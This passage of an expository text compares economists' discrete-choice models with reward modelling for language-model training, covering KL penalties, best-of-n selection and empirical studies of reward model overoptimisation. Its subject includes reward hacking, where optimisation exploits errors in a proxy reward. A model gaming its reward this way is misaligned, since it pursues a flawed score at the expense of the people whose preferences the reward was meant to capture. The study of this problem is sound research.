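In this example, every annotator is consistent and only the pooled choices cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) examines when pooled choices could come from a mixture of consistent people. With three options, any ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a population of consistent people the shares agreeing with each statement can't add up to more than 2. This remains true if people's utilities include random errors, because each draw of the errors produces a ranking. The example's shares add up to exactly 2. If each share were 80 percent, they would add up to 2.4, and pooling alone couldn't explain the cycle.

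When the sum is 2 or less, a developer needs repeated judgements of all three pairs by the same person. One round isn't enough, because someone who finds all three comparisons a toss-up will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Cycles seem to be rare among AI models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1 for models choosing between portfolios. The models violated IIA more than any other axiom.

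The source of a cycle affects what a developer can do about it. If the cycle comes from pooling different people's preferences, each person still has a utility function, and the average of these functions ranks the responses without a cycle. If one person's stable preferences cycle, that person has no utility function to average. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a model that adds a separate cyclic term to the Bradley–Terry score. Such a model can represent both kinds of cycle, but a developer often can't tell from anonymous comparisons which kind it has fitted.

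## Measuring a utility function compared with maximising it

Economists seldom estimate a utility function in order to find the option that maximises it. They usually want a trade-off or a forecast, and many of these targets can stay accurate when the choice model is wrong:

| Target | Example | When it survives a wrong choice model |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a coefficient | Whether commuters dislike longer trips | Under mild conditions |
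| Ratio of coefficients | The value of an hour | If only the error distribution is wrong and the features are jointly normal |
| Average partial effect | How many more people drive if driving saves another minute | If the model leaves out only tastes that are unrelated to the features |
| Predicted share near the data | How many people will drive on similar trips next year | If the model fits the observed shares |
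| Utility gained from an option | What a new bus line is worth to its riders | Rarely, because the answer depends on the assumed errors |

When researchers use a choice model to estimate an average effect or make a forecast, overestimates of utility on some trips can offset underestimates on others. Preference training instead searches for the responses with the highest estimated reward, so it tends to find those whose reward is overestimated.

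An error too small to matter in a forecast can also have a large effect on a policy. Suppose 97.7 percent of annotators prefer one response to another, but the model predicts 98.7 percent. A transport planner would ignore an error of one percentage point. In log odds the error is 0.58, and with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 it multiplies the policy's odds of giving the preferred response over the other by about 330. If the true share were 50 percent and the model predicted 51, the odds would change by a factor of only 1.5.

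### Reward scale and the KL budget

Under a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c.

A developer can undo a common factor by training policies with several values of β, having people judge the results and keeping the best. Alternatively, the developer can fix a KL budget, as Kallus does, and choose the β that uses all of it. Finding β takes a one-dimensional search on held-out prompts, and the error from this search shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of prompts.

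Neither method works if the factor differs between prompts. In the earlier example, two prompts had the same true reward gap of 2, but noisier annotators on the second reduced its fitted gap to 0.5. Suppose the prompts are equally common and the reference policy splits evenly between the two responses to each. With the true rewards and β = 1, the policy picks the better response 88 percent of the time on both prompts, and the average KL divergence is 0.33. With the fitted rewards, the same average KL divergence requires β = 0.56, and the policy picks the better response 97 percent of the time on the first prompt and 71 percent on the second. No β can make these percentages equal, because the odds of picking the better response on the first prompt are always the fourth power of the odds on the second.

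A separate KL budget for each prompt would cancel the distortion here, but it would make the policy move just as far on prompts where the responses hardly differ in quality. It would not help if the distortion varied between responses to the same prompt, as when the wrong link function inflates large gaps more than small ones.

### What a new product is worth

Economists come closest to the developer's problem when they estimate how much people gain from a new product. In a logit, the expected utility of a person's best option is log Σ exp(V), plus a constant. Dividing this by the utility of a dollar converts it into money. For the commuters, whose utility of a dollar is 0.2, adding a red bus identical to the blue one raises the figure by $1.77 a trip, although the red bus is worth nothing to them. With 100 identical buses, the gain over a single bus would be $18.82, because the logit gives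 each bus an independent error and the expected value of the largest error rises with the number of buses.

Petrin (2002), in *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products*, measured how much this matters for the minivan, which Chrysler introduced in 1984. The gain is the amount of money that would make a minivan buyer as well off without minivans. Petrin estimated it with four models and split it into a part from the car's recorded features and a part from the logit error, in 1982–84 dollars:

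| Model | Average gain per buyer | From recorded features | From the logit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $13,652 | −$81,469 | $95,121 |
| Logit, corrected for unrecorded quality that raises prices | $7,414 | −$44,249 | $51,663 |
| Tastes that vary between people | $3,171 | −$820 | $3,991 |
| Varying tastes, with survey data on buyers | $1,247 | $851 | $396 |

According to the first model, buyers would have paid an average of $22,374 for a car that cost about $8,700. The model's estimates also imply that buyers strongly disliked the car's recorded features and bought it only because of a very large unexplained liking for it.

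The logit formula explains the size of the first two estimates. Removing an option with market share s costs the average consumer −log(1 − s)/a dollars, where a is the utility of a dollar. For a small share this is about s/a, or 1/a per buyer, whatever the product is like. In Petrin's two logits, a is estimated at 0.07 and 0.13 per thousand dollars, which implies gains of about $14,300 and $7,700 per buyer for any car with a small market share.

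The last model did better because Petrin added survey averages, such as the average family size of minivan buyers. With these, the model could attribute more of the demand for minivans to large families' tastes and less to the error term.

In *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models* (working paper 2002, published 2005), Ackerberg and Rysman trace the problem to the assumption that every added product differs from the others in an entirely new way. They propose two corrections: adding a term to utility that depends on the number of products, and letting the spread of the errors shrink as that number grows. In one simulation of crowded markets, going from two products to ten raised consumers' welfare by 23.6 percent, but the estimate from a standard nested logit was 53.8 percent.

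They also applied the corrections to data on how often households used 428 Yellow Pages directories. The standard logit implied that going from one directory to eight would raise welfare by more than 400 percent. With the corrections, the increase was 145 or 109 percent, depending on the correction. About 77 percent of people in the data had only one or two directories and almost nobody had eight, so the result depends heavily on what each model assumes about the errors.

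A wrong assumption about the errors can distort some estimates and barely affect others, so the standard model doesn't always get welfare wrong. In another simulation, new products only took shelf space from old ones, so the true welfare gain was zero. The nested logit estimated a gain of 0.6 percent, but it put the average own-price elasticity at −32 when the true value was −1.2.

### Selecting the best of n responses

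Every score from a reward model contains an estimation error, even though the model doesn't add an error term to its scores. Each additional response the policy considers brings another draw of that estimation error, much as each new car in Petrin's logit brought another draw of the error term.

Suppose a developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. True rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first case, each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. In the second, the reward model is exact except that it gives a score of 5 to one response in a thousand whose true reward is −5.

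| n | KL divergence | Estimated reward, noisy model | True reward, noisy model | True reward, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.97 |

The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The noisy model's errors average zero over all responses, but error makes up half of the selected response's score. The true reward still rises with n. With the flawed model, the true reward peaks and then collapses, because 63 percent of samples of 1,000 responses contain a flawed one, which the model then selects. The estimated reward meanwhile rises to 4.35. Yet the flawed model picks the better of two random responses 99.8 percent of the time, so a test of pairwise accuracy would hardly reveal the flaw.

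### Measurements of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this effect systematically. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which 90,000 served to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

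best of n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve with n up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. If the proxies' errors were all independent normal noise, the true reward would keep rising instead of declining, as in the first case above, so at least some of the errors must behave more like the flaw in the second case.

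*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace gold rewards. Dropping the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in RLHF, DPO and selection among sampled responses.

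The newest measurements concern how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to select among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the gold reward at the best n.

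This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, log M explained 99.0 percent, and the square root of M explained 80.3 percent. The experiment therefore shows that returns diminish steeply, but the exact curve is less certain. The pattern held when the researchers drew the labels from a Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

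Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation s. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most K, then

average gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38 percent. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM). With a smaller budget the developer forgoes improvement, and with a larger one the policy risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

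The term 2pM arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and in this model the data carry no information about any others. Choosing a response outside the data therefore adds nothing to the expected reward. Real reward models, however, generalise to new responses. Every test prompt in the experiment was new, so all the measured gains came from generalisation, which the theory represents only crudely, through p.

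### Three causes that the experiments do not separate

Overestimated rewards can come from sampling error, gaps in coverage or a wrong choice model. Sampling error shrinks as the developer collects more comparisons of the same kind. Gaps in coverage remain until annotators judge the kinds of responses missing from the data. A wrong choice model can leave the reward wrong even with unlimited judgements of every pair.

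The experiments on overoptimisation provide little evidence about the last of these. In both Gao and colleagues' and Aouad and colleagues' work, one reward function produced all the labels, so no annotators disagreed about what makes a good response. Gao and colleagues' labels always favoured the response with the higher gold reward, so they contained no ordering mistakes, although a logistic link is strictly wrong for them. Aouad and colleagues' noisy labels followed the same model that the proxies fit. Peak rewards were still limited, so a correct choice model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Neither study measured how much worse overoptimisation becomes when tastes differ or noise is uneven.

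### Fresh comparisons

A developer can have annotators judge the new policy's own responses and then refit the reward model. This works well when the problem is missing coverage. In the example of the flawed reward model, 100 random pairs from the reference policy have an 18 percent chance of including a flawed response. The policy that picks the best of 1,000 responses produces a flawed response 63 percent of the time, so ten of its responses would almost certainly expose the flaw.

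Collecting new comparisons from the updated policy can also reduce the harm from a wrong link function. If the new policy's responses are closer to one another in quality, the reward gaps between them are small, and for small gaps the common link functions differ almost only in scale. A reward model refitted to these comparisons then approximates choices well among the responses the policy now produces.

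New rounds of annotation can't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. In the earlier example of a narrow majority for a harmful option, the pooled logit gave the option a reward of 0.10, although its average utility was −0.2. New annotators from the same population will prefer the harmful option just as often, however many rounds the developer runs.

### Penalties for uncertainty

One could also penalise imprecise reward estimates, for instance by ranking responses by the lower limits of their confidence intervals, as Liu, Lu and Sun's method allows. This changes which response is selected only if some estimates are more precise than others. In the first case of the best-of-n example, all the estimates are equally imprecise, so every response would receive the same penalty and the choice would stay the same. The penalty is more useful when some responses resemble the training data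 and others don't, provided the reward model can distinguish between them.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by using each to select from up to 405 responses. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its own selections the highest scores, but a separate gold model rated those selections lowest. The gold model rated a Bayesian reward model's selections highest. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from representing uncertainty and how much from the method's other restrictions.

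Confidence intervals shrink towards the pseudo-true value, so they offer no lasting protection against a wrong choice model. With 100 judgements of the option that wins 52.6 percent of comparisons, a typical 95 percent interval for its reward starts at −0.29, and a cautious developer would reject the option, which is the right decision but only by luck. With 10,000 judgements, the interval starts at 0.06, and a developer following the same rule would wrongly accept the option.

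### Staying near the reference policy

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a KL penalty can make separate penalties for uncertainty unnecessary. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β gives every response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy's. It therefore can't put all its probability on responses that the reference policy hardly ever produces.

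Their procedure repeatedly compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference, refits the preference model by maximum likelihood and updates the policy. The total shortfall from the best policy grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. However, the guarantee includes a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1. It also assumes that the true preference model is among those the developer fits, so it covers sampling error but not misspecification.

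Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had a more limited benefit in practice. In their reinforcement-learning runs, it acted like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold reward at any given distance from the initial policy. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Staying close also requires a sensible reward scale. In the example of the flawed reward model, a policy trained with β = 1 produces a flawed response 8 percent of the time and has an average true reward of 0.50. With β = 0.5, it produces a flawed response 75 percent of the time and its average true reward is −3.2. A developer who kept β at 1 would get this second policy if the rewards came out twice as large.

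For the option that hurts people on average, the penalty can only limit the damage. If the reference policy chooses this option half the time and otherwise an alternative worth zero, average utility starts at −0.10. Training lowers it to −0.105 at β = 1 and −0.148 at β = 0.1. Any move away from the reference policy under this reward lowers average utility, so no value of β improves on the reference policy.
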